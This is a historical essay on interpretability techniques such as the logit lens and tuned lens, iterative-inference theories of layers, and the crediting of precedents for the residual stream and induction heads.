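The tuned lens trains part of its readout and reuses the rest. Belrose and colleagues describe it as a kind of probe and compare it to model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. Stitching uses a learned map to join the early layers of one frozen network to the later layers of another, whereas the tuned lens joins a middle layer directly to the same model's unembedding.

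A translation study from March 2020 is a closer match than either. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Word Translation of Transformer Layers*, froze a trained English–German transformer and learned a 512 × 512 matrix A for each layer. They applied it to the layer's vectors and passed the result to the model's own output layer:

softmax(W_U A_ℓ x)

Apart from normalisation, this is the tuned lens without its constant b. In the half of the model that produces the translation, the readout predicted the next token correctly 14 per cent of the time from the embeddings, 34 per cent after layer 3, 55 per cent after layer 4 and 71 per cent after layer 6. These predictions improved with depth, unlike BERT's reconstruction of its input. Xu and colleagues also bypassed parts of individual layers. Layer 4's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points without its attention to the English sentence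 and by 16 without its attention to the German words so far.

Their results for the half that reads the English sentence are harder to interpret. They used the model's attention weights to match English words with German ones, and got 41 per cent accuracy from the English embeddings alone. They concluded that translation starts before the first layer. But a readout matrix trained on English–German pairs could learn some word-for-word translation itself, so part of the 41 per cent may come from the matrix rather than the model.

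The readouts differ in how much they reuse and what they are for:

| Readout | Trained or reused | Where it reads | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep supervision | new classifiers, trained with the network | hidden layers | easier training |
| BranchyNet | new exits, trained with the network | one or two middle points | faster answers |
| Depth-adaptive transformer | separate or shared output matrices, trained with the network | every block that writes the translation | faster translation |
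| Linear probes | new classifiers, with no effect on the network | any layer | finding what information is present |
| Class activation maps | final weights reused | positions in one late layer | locating evidence in an image |
| Temporal generalisation | new classifier, reused at other moments | moments in a brain recording | tracking how activity patterns change |
| Kao and colleagues | output layer reused | every layer | testing whether words stay readable |
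| Logit lens | unembedding reused | every layer | following a prediction |
| Xu and colleagues | learned matrix, output layer reused | every layer | following a translation |
| Tuned lens | learned matrix and constant, unembedding reused | every layer | following a prediction |

Xu and colleagues used the tuned lens's main design three years earlier, but they were analysing a trained model, so their study still belongs to interpretability. The largest remaining difference is that they trained each matrix to produce the correct translation, while Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's own output. At the last layer, Xu and colleagues' readout was right 70.80 per cent of the time and the unmodified model 70.56 per cent. The gap is tiny, but a readout that can be more accurate than the model does not simply report the model's prediction. Xu and colleagues applied this by building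 an extra matrix into new translation models, which raised the models' BLEU scores by about 0.4.

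## Where did the idea that layers refine a guess come from?

Applying the output layer to a middle layer makes most sense if the network already has a rough answer there and uses the remaining layers to improve it. Researchers call this view iterative inference. The older view is that each layer builds a new level of representation from the one before. In that view, an image network might detect edges in one layer, shapes in the next and whole animals after that, so a classifier trained on animal features would produce nothing sensible when applied to the edge layer.

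### An algorithm turned into layers

Many algorithms start with a guess and improve it by repeating the same step. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, turned one of these into a neural network. Sparse coding describes an input, such as a small patch of an image, as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. An algorithm called ISTA finds the coefficients Z by starting from zero and repeating

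Z_{k+1} = h(WX + SZ_k)

Here X is the input, W measures how well each pattern matches it, and S makes similar patterns compete. The function h moves each number a fixed distance towards zero, or sets it to zero if it is already closer than that.

Suppose the dictionary has two fairly similar patterns and the input is exactly the first one. In this example, WX is (0.5, 0.3), S has the rows (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.5), and h moves each number by 0.1. The first three guesses are (0.4, 0.2), (0.54, 0.18) and (0.62, 0.13), and the guesses eventually settle at (0.8, 0). The first guess uses both patterns, and the later steps remove the second.

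Waiting for the guesses to settle is slow, so Gregor and LeCun turned a fixed number of steps into the layers of a network. They then trained W, S and the distance in h to bring the last layer's output as close as possible to the finished answer. One version, based on a faster algorithm than ISTA, matched that algorithm's error with a tenth of the computation. They warned that running the network for more steps than it was trained for might not bring it closer to the true answer.

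Gregor and LeCun's network is a precedent from outside interpretability for layers that refine a guess. But they designed it to do this and trained it towards a known answer, so its success is no reason to think that ordinary networks work this way.

### Estimates of the same feature

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, used refinement to explain networks that nobody had designed to refine a guess. They wanted to know why residual networks still work after layers are deleted or reordered. If each layer built a new level of representation, deleting or moving one would give the next layer input it couldn't use. Veit and colleagues' view of these networks as ensembles didn't explain how a layer could cope with such changes.

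Greff and colleagues proposed that all the blocks in a stage, the part of a network where vectors keep the same size, estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others improve it. A new level of representation begins only where the size changes. They expressed this as a condition on averages:

E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0

Here a_i^k is the value of feature i after block k, A_i is the value it is converging to, and E is the average over inputs. Suppose the feature should converge to 2, 4 and 6 for three images. An early block gives 3, 2 and 7, so the errors are 1, −2 and 1, which average zero. A later block gives 2.5, 3 and 6.5. The errors still average zero but are half as large.

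They tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 photographs. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks seemed to underestimate the final values.

However, even poor estimates can meet the condition on averages. In the example, 6, 2 and 4 would also satisfy it as estimates of 2, 4 and 6. The shrinking spread is better evidence, but A_i is unknown, so measuring the spread requires a substitute for it. If that substitute was the stage's own final output, the spread had to reach zero by the end regardless of what the blocks did.

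Greff and colleagues also found a case where refinement worked less well. In a language model that builds words from characters, perplexity was 92.6 with ordinary layers at one point in the model, 91.3 with residual layers there, and 79.1 with highway layers, whose gates can replace old values. They suggested that some tasks require a network to replace features as well as refine them.

A transformer's vectors never change size, so by this account the whole model would be a single stage. Yet each vector starts by representing the current token and ends by representing a prediction of the next one. What it represents must therefore change along the way, even though no boundary in the architecture marks where.

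### Steps down the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. If a block adds a small vector F to the stream h, then

loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F · g

where g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Here loss(h) is the loss the network would have if its final classifier read h directly, as the unembedding does in the logit lens. If g is (2, −1) and a block adds (−0.1, 0.2), then F · g is −0.4 and the loss falls by about 0.4. Applying the formula to one block after another gives the final loss as a starting loss plus a term for each block. Training lowers the total, so it encourages each block to write in a direction that reduces the loss. The approximation works only if the blocks make small changes.

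They measured the cosine similarity between F and g in four ResNets. It was negative for every block, as predicted, and more strongly negative in the higher blocks. For the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1. The vectors there have 4,096 entries, and random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a cosine of −0.1 means that 99 per cent of the block's output, measured by squared length, is perpendicular to the gradient, so most of the output is not a direct step down the loss.

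Jastrzębski and colleagues also connected the final classifier to each block in the last stage, where the vectors were the right size. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. This is the same operation as the logit lens, applied to an image network three years earlier. The experiment tested a theory of why the middle layers should be readable.

If layers repeat a single step, they should also be able to share the same weights. The researchers ran the last block 20 more times, scaling down its output to keep the values from exploding. Accuracy on images near the boundary between two classes rose from 43 to 53 per cent, but the test set had only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images, and the loss on the whole test set went up. They also trained a 110-layer network with shared weights in its upper blocks, which worked badly until each repetition had its own batch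 normalisation. Its error was then 6.62 per cent, compared with 6.99 for an ordinary network with about as many parameters and 6.13 for the 110-layer network without sharing.

Some blocks did much more than refine the vector. In two of the four networks, the first block changed it by up to twice its original length, and deleting that block ruined the network's performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that lower blocks tend to build representations and higher blocks tend to refine them.

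Both of these studies analysed trained networks, so iterative inference was part of interpretability before anyone applied it to transformers. The idea also had a source in neuroscience, as Liao and Poggio had argued in 2016 that ResNets resemble recurrent networks and might imitate repeated processing in the visual cortex.

### One layer used many times

*Universal Transformers* (2018) built repetition into the transformer. Its design applies the same attention and MLP weights at every step, and describes the steps as "consecutive revisions" of the vector at each position. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) gives the update as

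H′ = norm(H + Attention(H))

H″ = norm(H′ + Transition(H′))

where H holds the vectors for all positions and Transition is usually an MLP. The model can repeat the update as many times as it needs.

Because the same weights take their own output as input, there is good reason for the coordinates to stay the same from step to step. This reason doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer, which has different weights in each layer. But even shared weights don't guarantee a readable guess at each step. A computer repeats the same basic cycle of operations, and its intermediate results may look nothing like the final answer.

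The logit lens therefore works only if the layers refine an estimate of the next token and store it in what Barez and colleagues call a format that the output layer expects. If both conditions hold, stopping early gives the model's current guess. nostalgebraist's imaginary model, which rotates its vectors at every layer, could meet the first condition but not the second.

### Building first and refining later

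Deleting and reordering layers has much the same effect on language models as on ResNets. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy, except when the change was at either end of the network. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of the middle layers matters less than their presence.

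Lad and colleagues proposed that a transformer's layers work in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next group builds features from context. The logit lens shows very little progress towards a prediction in these layers, although other studies find that probes improve. From about halfway, neurons that raise the logits of particular tokens become common, and the lens's readings approach the final output. In the last layers, neurons that lower logits outnumber those that raise them. On this account, only the second half of a transformer refines a prediction.

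Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten mathematical word problems. They compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it was added to. In much of the first half of the model, the outputs pointed against the stream, which they interpret as erasing features. This changed sharply around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. Their outputs were also smaller relative to the stream, and the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth.

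Some of the shrinkage occurs because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the rest, the fifth addition would be half as long as the stream it was added to, and the 65th an eighth as long. But that decline would be smooth, so it can't explain a sharp drop in the middle.

Csordás and colleagues varied the difficulty of maths problems and the number of reasoning steps in factual questions, and found that neither change made the model rely more on its later layers. This seems to conflict with Belrose and colleagues' finding that the tuned lens's top answer settles in later layers on harder questions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse of depth across several model sizes and training methods, but cautions that the measures need better validation.

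Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) explains that if each layer builds a new level, networks of different depths should have similar early layers, and the deeper network should add further levels after them. Layer 5 of a 10-layer model would then match layer 5 of a 20-layer model. Csordás and colleagues instead found the best matches at the same relative depth, which would pair layer 5 with layer 10. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

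A computation can spread out in this way without refining a single guess. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of different depths on artificial data and compared them with an algorithm that solves the same task in seven steps, first encoding the input and then decoding it. The transformers spread these steps over however many layers they had. Finding that models match at the same relative depth is therefore evidence against the idea that each layer adds one new level, but not against the idea that the layers carry out a sequence of different operations.

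### How much of the convergence comes from the lens?

Smooth progress under a lens can arise without refinement. The vector at a middle layer is part of the final sum with which it is compared. If the layers added perpendicular vectors of equal length, the sum halfway through would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the final one, rising to 0.95 after 90 per cent of the layers. Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If ten predictions each appear abruptly at a different layer, their average accuracy rises in ten even steps. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may have hidden differences between token types in their results.

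A trained lens can also make a model look as if it is improving a guess when it isn't. Suppose the next word must be "is", "are", "was" or "were", and all four are equally common. One layer determines that the subject is plural, and a later layer determines that the sentence is in the past tense. A lens trained to match the final output would give "were" a probability of 25 per cent before the first of these layers, 50 per cent after it and 100 per cent after the second. The probability rises because each layer adds a separate fact, and neither layer has revised anything.

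*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) proposes that early layers guess common tokens and later layers heavily revise those guesses. But the constant that a tuned lens adds can favour common tokens regardless of what the layer contains, so evidence for an early guess has to show that the model itself uses that guess.

The layer at which a prediction first appears depends partly on the lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding the middle layers directly gave an accuracy of 5 to 8 per cent, while a learned linear lens gave 30 to 36 per cent. In one circuit, the learned lens showed signs of the answer six layers earlier. Differences between groups of tokens may depend less on the lens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens settled later than common ones in five Pythia models, and the gap under the tuned lens was 0.73 to 1.25 times the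 gap under the logit lens.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) used artificial grammars, for which the best possible predictions are known. A new readout trained at each layer showed that the second half of the network progressively improved its prediction of the last token, using information the model had already gathered about phrases. This agrees with the division that Lad and Csordás found in ordinary language models. But training a new readout at each layer can turn separate facts into a steadily improving prediction, as in the example with "were".

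Csordás and colleagues also ran a test without a lens, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it had little effect on later layers' outputs and almost none on later tokens. This is good evidence that the late layers work on the current prediction. It is weaker evidence for iteration, because each step of Gregor and LeCun's network depends on the previous guess, while Llama's late layers depend little on one another and seem closer to making separate contributions to the next-token prediction.

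There is also evidence for real correction. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites several studies of self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for errors in earlier ones. To do that, a later layer has to respond to what the earlier layers have written.

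## Did the authors know of these precedents?

Belrose and colleagues took the idea that layers refine a guess directly from earlier work on image networks. They credit Jastrzębski and colleagues with the argument that each layer should push the loss down, and repeated the measurement behind it on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the vector the layer added pointed against the gradient at least 95 per cent of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but nearly all were below −0.0006, and only 5 per cent of random pairs of vectors of the same dimension fell below that value. They also deleted layers one at a time, as Veit and colleagues had done with ResNets, and found that only the first layer was crucial.

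It is rarely this easy to establish that an idea came from an earlier paper. A citation shows that somebody on the project knew of the paper by the time of publication, perhaps only after finishing the work. A missing citation could mean that nobody knew of the paper, or that somebody did but thought it too remote to mention. A precedent counts here as credited if the later authors cite it for the relevant idea, as reinvented if there is positive evidence that they reached the idea without it, and as undetermined otherwise.

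### The residual stream and the algebra of heads

Elhage and colleagues trace the construction of models with a residual stream to Schmidhuber's group, naming highway networks and LSTMs. That credit covers the architecture but not the name "residual stream", which two groups had used in 2016, or the description of layers reading from and writing to a shared state, which appears in the DenseNet paper of the same year. They write that they prefer "residual stream" to "embedding", which leaves open whether they coined the term or found it elsewhere.

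They certainly knew about the logit lens. They say that it explores the same linear structure they exploit, and that they made a similar observation but drew a different conclusion. The logit lens decodes the residual stream itself. Although their paper made the stream famous, they decided that it "isn't actually the fundamental object to study" because it is only a sum, and that it was more natural to multiply out the weights and see how each part of the sum reaches the logits. This acknowledgement documents a link between two of the four candidates, the logit lens and the residual stream, but doesn't establish that the lens gave them the idea.

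They are modest about the mathematics. Near the start, they say they don't claim that any of their conceptual points are necessarily new. Later they write that most of their mathematical observations "aren't in themselves novel", and call the paths of Dong and colleagues the most striking earlier example. Where they know of no earlier paper, they assume that some researchers who think hard about transformers had already noticed the same thing. This assumption is generous and can't be checked, since they name nobody, but it means we shouldn't read a missing citation in their paper as a claim to have been first.

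Although Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic credit Dong and colleagues, it is unclear whether they expanded the paths before or after reading Dong and colleagues' paper. That paper came out in March 2021. The contributions statement in Elhage and colleagues' paper says the framework grew out of conversations and experiments among four people over the year before December 2021, so the work could have begun before March. They describe Dong and colleagues as "deriving the same structure we find", which sounds more like recognising a match than acknowledging a source.

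Elhage and colleagues also cite two groups that had merged attention matrices, but they cite them for related ideas. Kobayashi and colleagues had merged a head's value and output matrices, but are cited for a way of drawing attention patterns in which each weight is multiplied by the length of the value vector. Elhage and colleagues say that this group had "also recently introduced" the method, and the "also" suggests that the Anthropic researchers had thought of it themselves. They cite Cordonnier and colleagues for the link between attention and convolution. That group's other 2020 paper, which merged the query and key matrices, is the closer precedent. These citations show that the Anthropic researchers knew of work by both groups, but not that they got the matrix products from them.

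The strongest influence came from earlier work within interpretability. Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, had worked on the circuits of image models, and Elhage and colleagues present their paper as an attempt to do something similar for language models. They explain that the approach had to change because attention heads had no equivalent in image networks, and because a QK circuit depends on the product of two inputs instead of on a single input. As a precedent for such products, they cite Goh and colleagues, who had studied them between the image and text halves of a single system. They also trace the word "skip-trigram" to "skip-gram", a term in a well-known paper on word embeddings by Mikolov and colleagues.

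### Who found induction heads, and what they had read

The contributions statement credits Olah with discovering induction heads and Neel Nanda with greatly improving the group's thinking about how heads compose, but cautions that nobody could disentangle all the contributions. Olsson and colleagues write that "we discovered" these heads and explain that they are named after inductive reasoning: if B followed A earlier in a text, one infers that B will follow A again. The name has no connection with associative recall, copying mechanisms or caches, so it would not alert a reader who knew that literature to the similarity.

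Olsson and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues' work on scaling laws for the method of comparing losses at different positions. They note that the same work found that one-layer transformers follow different scaling laws from deeper ones, and suggest that the absence of induction heads may be the reason. They treat the existence of previous-token heads as widely accepted. Besides the discovery itself, they claim to be the first, as far as they know, to explain an abrupt change during training in terms of a network's internal mechanism, in this case induction heads, and the first to connect large-scale measures such as loss to circuits.

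Olsson and colleagues list 51 references, none of them on Neural Turing Machines, pointer networks, the neural cache or data compression. They cite Jesse Vig's tool for visualising attention, but not his study with Belinkov, which may contain a picture of an induction head. They do discuss one resemblance, to attention in translation networks. Suppose a network is translating "the cat sleeps" into French, has written "le", and is about to write "chat". It attends to "cat". Diagrams usually label this step with the output, "chat", so the network appears to be simply pairing a word with its translation. If we label the step with the last word written, "le", the network is at the French equivalent of "the" and attends to the word after "the" in the English sentence. This is the pattern of an induction head with a loose match. Olsson and colleagues say they noticed the similarity "in retrospect",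 so they did not get the idea from it.

Olah knew about Neural Turing Machines. In 2016 he co-wrote an illustrated introduction to attention that explained how an NTM finds a row of memory by its content and then shifts its focus. The missing reference therefore can't mean that nobody involved knew of the precedent, but he may not have had it in mind five years later. According to the published account, the researchers noticed heads in a trained model that composed with a previous-token head, looked at where they attended, and worked out the rule from there. Published accounts are usually tidier than what happened, but people can find a mechanism in a set of weights without remembering that someone once built a similar one. Having seen the NTM's shift might also have made the pattern easier to recognise, so its influence on the work is undetermined.

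### Two lenses and their missing references

nostalgebraist opens *interpreting GPT* by describing an observation "which I have not seen made elsewhere". This was a statement about GPT-2's middle layers, and Kao and colleagues' study of BERT doesn't make it false. The only earlier view that nostalgebraist compares it with is that of Universal Transformers, whose designers saw the network as refining a guess. nostalgebraist also writes that other work on the insides of transformers had mostly looked at attention. That leaves out a large literature on probes, and suggests someone who was not following NLP research closely.

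In the comments under the post, one reader asked whether these were known facts and thought there might be a paper in them. Much later, another reader reported having just found Kao and colleagues' study under the title *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, wrote that it invents "essentially the same technique", and asked people to cite both. The study's other title, which is about duplicating layers to boost performance, would not have helped anyone searching for a way to read hidden vectors. Of all the precedents, this one has the strongest evidence of reinvention, because there is a statement from the time and no sign that its author was wrong about what they had seen.

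Belrose and colleagues acknowledge more precedents for the tuned lens. They credit nostalgebraist with introducing the logit lens and thank them for discussions. They classify the logit lens as an early-exit technique and cite systems that let easy inputs leave a network early, though not BranchyNet or the depth-adaptive translation model. Their measure of how many layers a prediction needs before it settles comes from Baldock and colleagues, who developed it for image networks. They also discuss probes and model stitching.

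They cite neither Kao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues, although Xu and colleagues had used much the same design three years earlier. They do cite Jastrzębski and colleagues, but only for the theory and gradient measurements. They don't credit that paper's most relevant experiment, which applied a ResNet's final classifier to its hidden layers, the same operation as the logit lens.

| Candidate | Earlier work | What the later authors did | Status |
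|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | LSTMs and highway networks | named them as the origin of the construction | credited |
| Residual stream | the name, and the language of reading and writing | gave no source | undetermined |
| Attention-head circuits | circuits in image models | presented their work as a continuation | credited |
| Attention-head circuits | expansion into paths | named it as the same structure | credited, influence unclear |
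| Attention-head circuits | merged matrices | cited the same researchers for other ideas | undetermined |
| Induction heads | previous-token heads | treated them as established | credited |
| Induction heads | Neural Turing Machines | did not cite them, though Olah knew of them | undetermined |
| Induction heads | neural cache and compression | did not cite them | undetermined |
| Logit lens | output layer applied to BERT's hidden layers | had not seen it done | reinvented |
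| Tuned lens | probes, early exits and stitching | discussed all three | credited |
| Tuned lens | learned matrices in a translation model | did not cite them | undetermined |

### The charge of renaming

Missing references like these led Saphra and Wiegreffe to complain more generally that current interpretability research often reinvents the methods of earlier NLP researchers, rediscovers their findings, and repeats their arguments about issues such as correlation and causation.

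Saphra and Wiegreffe, for example, describe how NLP researchers found that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. The researchers responded with better controls and simpler probes, and some designed probes that followed the model's own processing more closely. Saphra and Wiegreffe place the logit lens in this last group. They add that critics then raised the old objection that the logit lens gives a very incomplete account of what causes the model's output. They make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which they treat as probes trained without labels.

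This supports the charge that newcomers repeated an old debate, but not that they renamed an old technique, because a probe with its own weights is different from a model's unembedding. The closest precedent is the work of Kao and colleagues, who did use the same technique. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write about the history of the neglected literature, cite nostalgebraist instead when they introduce the logit lens.

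By contrast, they think the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier descriptions of individual heads, such as Kovaleva and colleagues', because it explained how pairs of heads interact. They report that it excited NLP researchers. They also call the mechanistic approach novel within computer vision. The best-documented version of the complaint therefore does not apply to induction heads.

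The complaint is also weaker against Elhage and colleagues than against the popular guides that start their history in 2021. Their paper has a section on earlier studies of attention heads, which they trace to Llion Jones's visualisations, and another on the wider study of BERT. They admit that they can't do justice to that work and refer readers to a review. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, NLP interpretability researchers, for their part, were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work.

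Work sometimes gets a new name without anyone claiming to have invented it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that people often use "mechanistic" for work by members of a particular community, whatever the method. They sort the papers in their own history by the lead authors' networks and background. Two groups could therefore publish the same analysis of an attention head, and only one of the papers would be called mechanistic. A student who searches for that word will find that paper and may reasonably conclude that it came first.

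The usual defence is that old mathematics can serve a new purpose. Elhage and colleagues say their contribution was to apply this kind of thinking to mechanistic interpretability. That is convincing for the merged query-key matrix, since Cordonnier and colleagues wanted it to design smaller attention layers. It is less convincing for the work of Kobayashi and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues, who were already trying to explain trained transformers. The main difference there is that Elhage and colleagues had a more ambitious aim, to follow the computation all the way from tokens to logits.

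The defence works only because the more ambitious project produced a result. To account for the whole computation, Elhage and colleagues had to explain why a head attends where it does, which Dong and colleagues' paths leave out, and this led them to K-composition.

Reinvention also causes problems besides hurt feelings. Kao and colleagues had reported in January 2020 that the readout worked poorly on the early layers of BERT-large. Anyone who knew that would have been less surprised when the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo in 2021. Xu and colleagues had also already published a possible remedy, their learned matrices.

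### What repeated discovery shows

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that many that look unique turn out not to be once somebody checks. Cormack's experience with the CT scanner fits this well, and so does the logit lens. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied a network's own classifier to its hidden layers in 2017, Kao and colleagues did the same with BERT in January 2020, and nostalgebraist did it with GPT-2 that August. Xu and colleagues introduced a version with a learned matrix in March 2020. Belrose and colleagues published another such version in 2023, and Din and colleagues proposed a similar method at about the same time.

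This cluster arose because, once a network has skip connections and vectors of constant length, its output layer can be applied to any hidden layer with one extra multiplication. The repeated discovery is evidence that the step was easy for anyone working with such networks, which counts against the idea that the technique needed a specifically mechanistic way of thinking. It is much weaker evidence about the value of the results, since these researchers looked at different models and asked different questions.

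These discoveries also weren't fully independent. The researchers all used residual networks, several had the same idea of refinement in mind, and Belrose and colleagues set out to improve on nostalgebraist's method. The induction rule is a better example of independent discovery, because programmers trying to shrink files and speech researchers trying to reduce errors were both working decades before the transformer.

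No independent discovery of K-composition is known. It may have been harder to find, or others may have had too little time to find it. Elhage and colleagues described it four years after transformers were introduced and nine months after the expansion into paths was published.

Hindsight creates the opposite problem, because we use the later idea to decide which details of the earlier work to notice and which to ignore. Olsson and colleagues could see induction in a translation diagram only because they already had the concept, and the same is true of anyone who now sees it in Vig and Belinkov's caption about repeated phrases. We can correct for this by asking whether the earlier researchers stated the rule themselves. Vig and Belinkov did not, but Graves and colleagues did when they explained how their network jumped to the item after a match.
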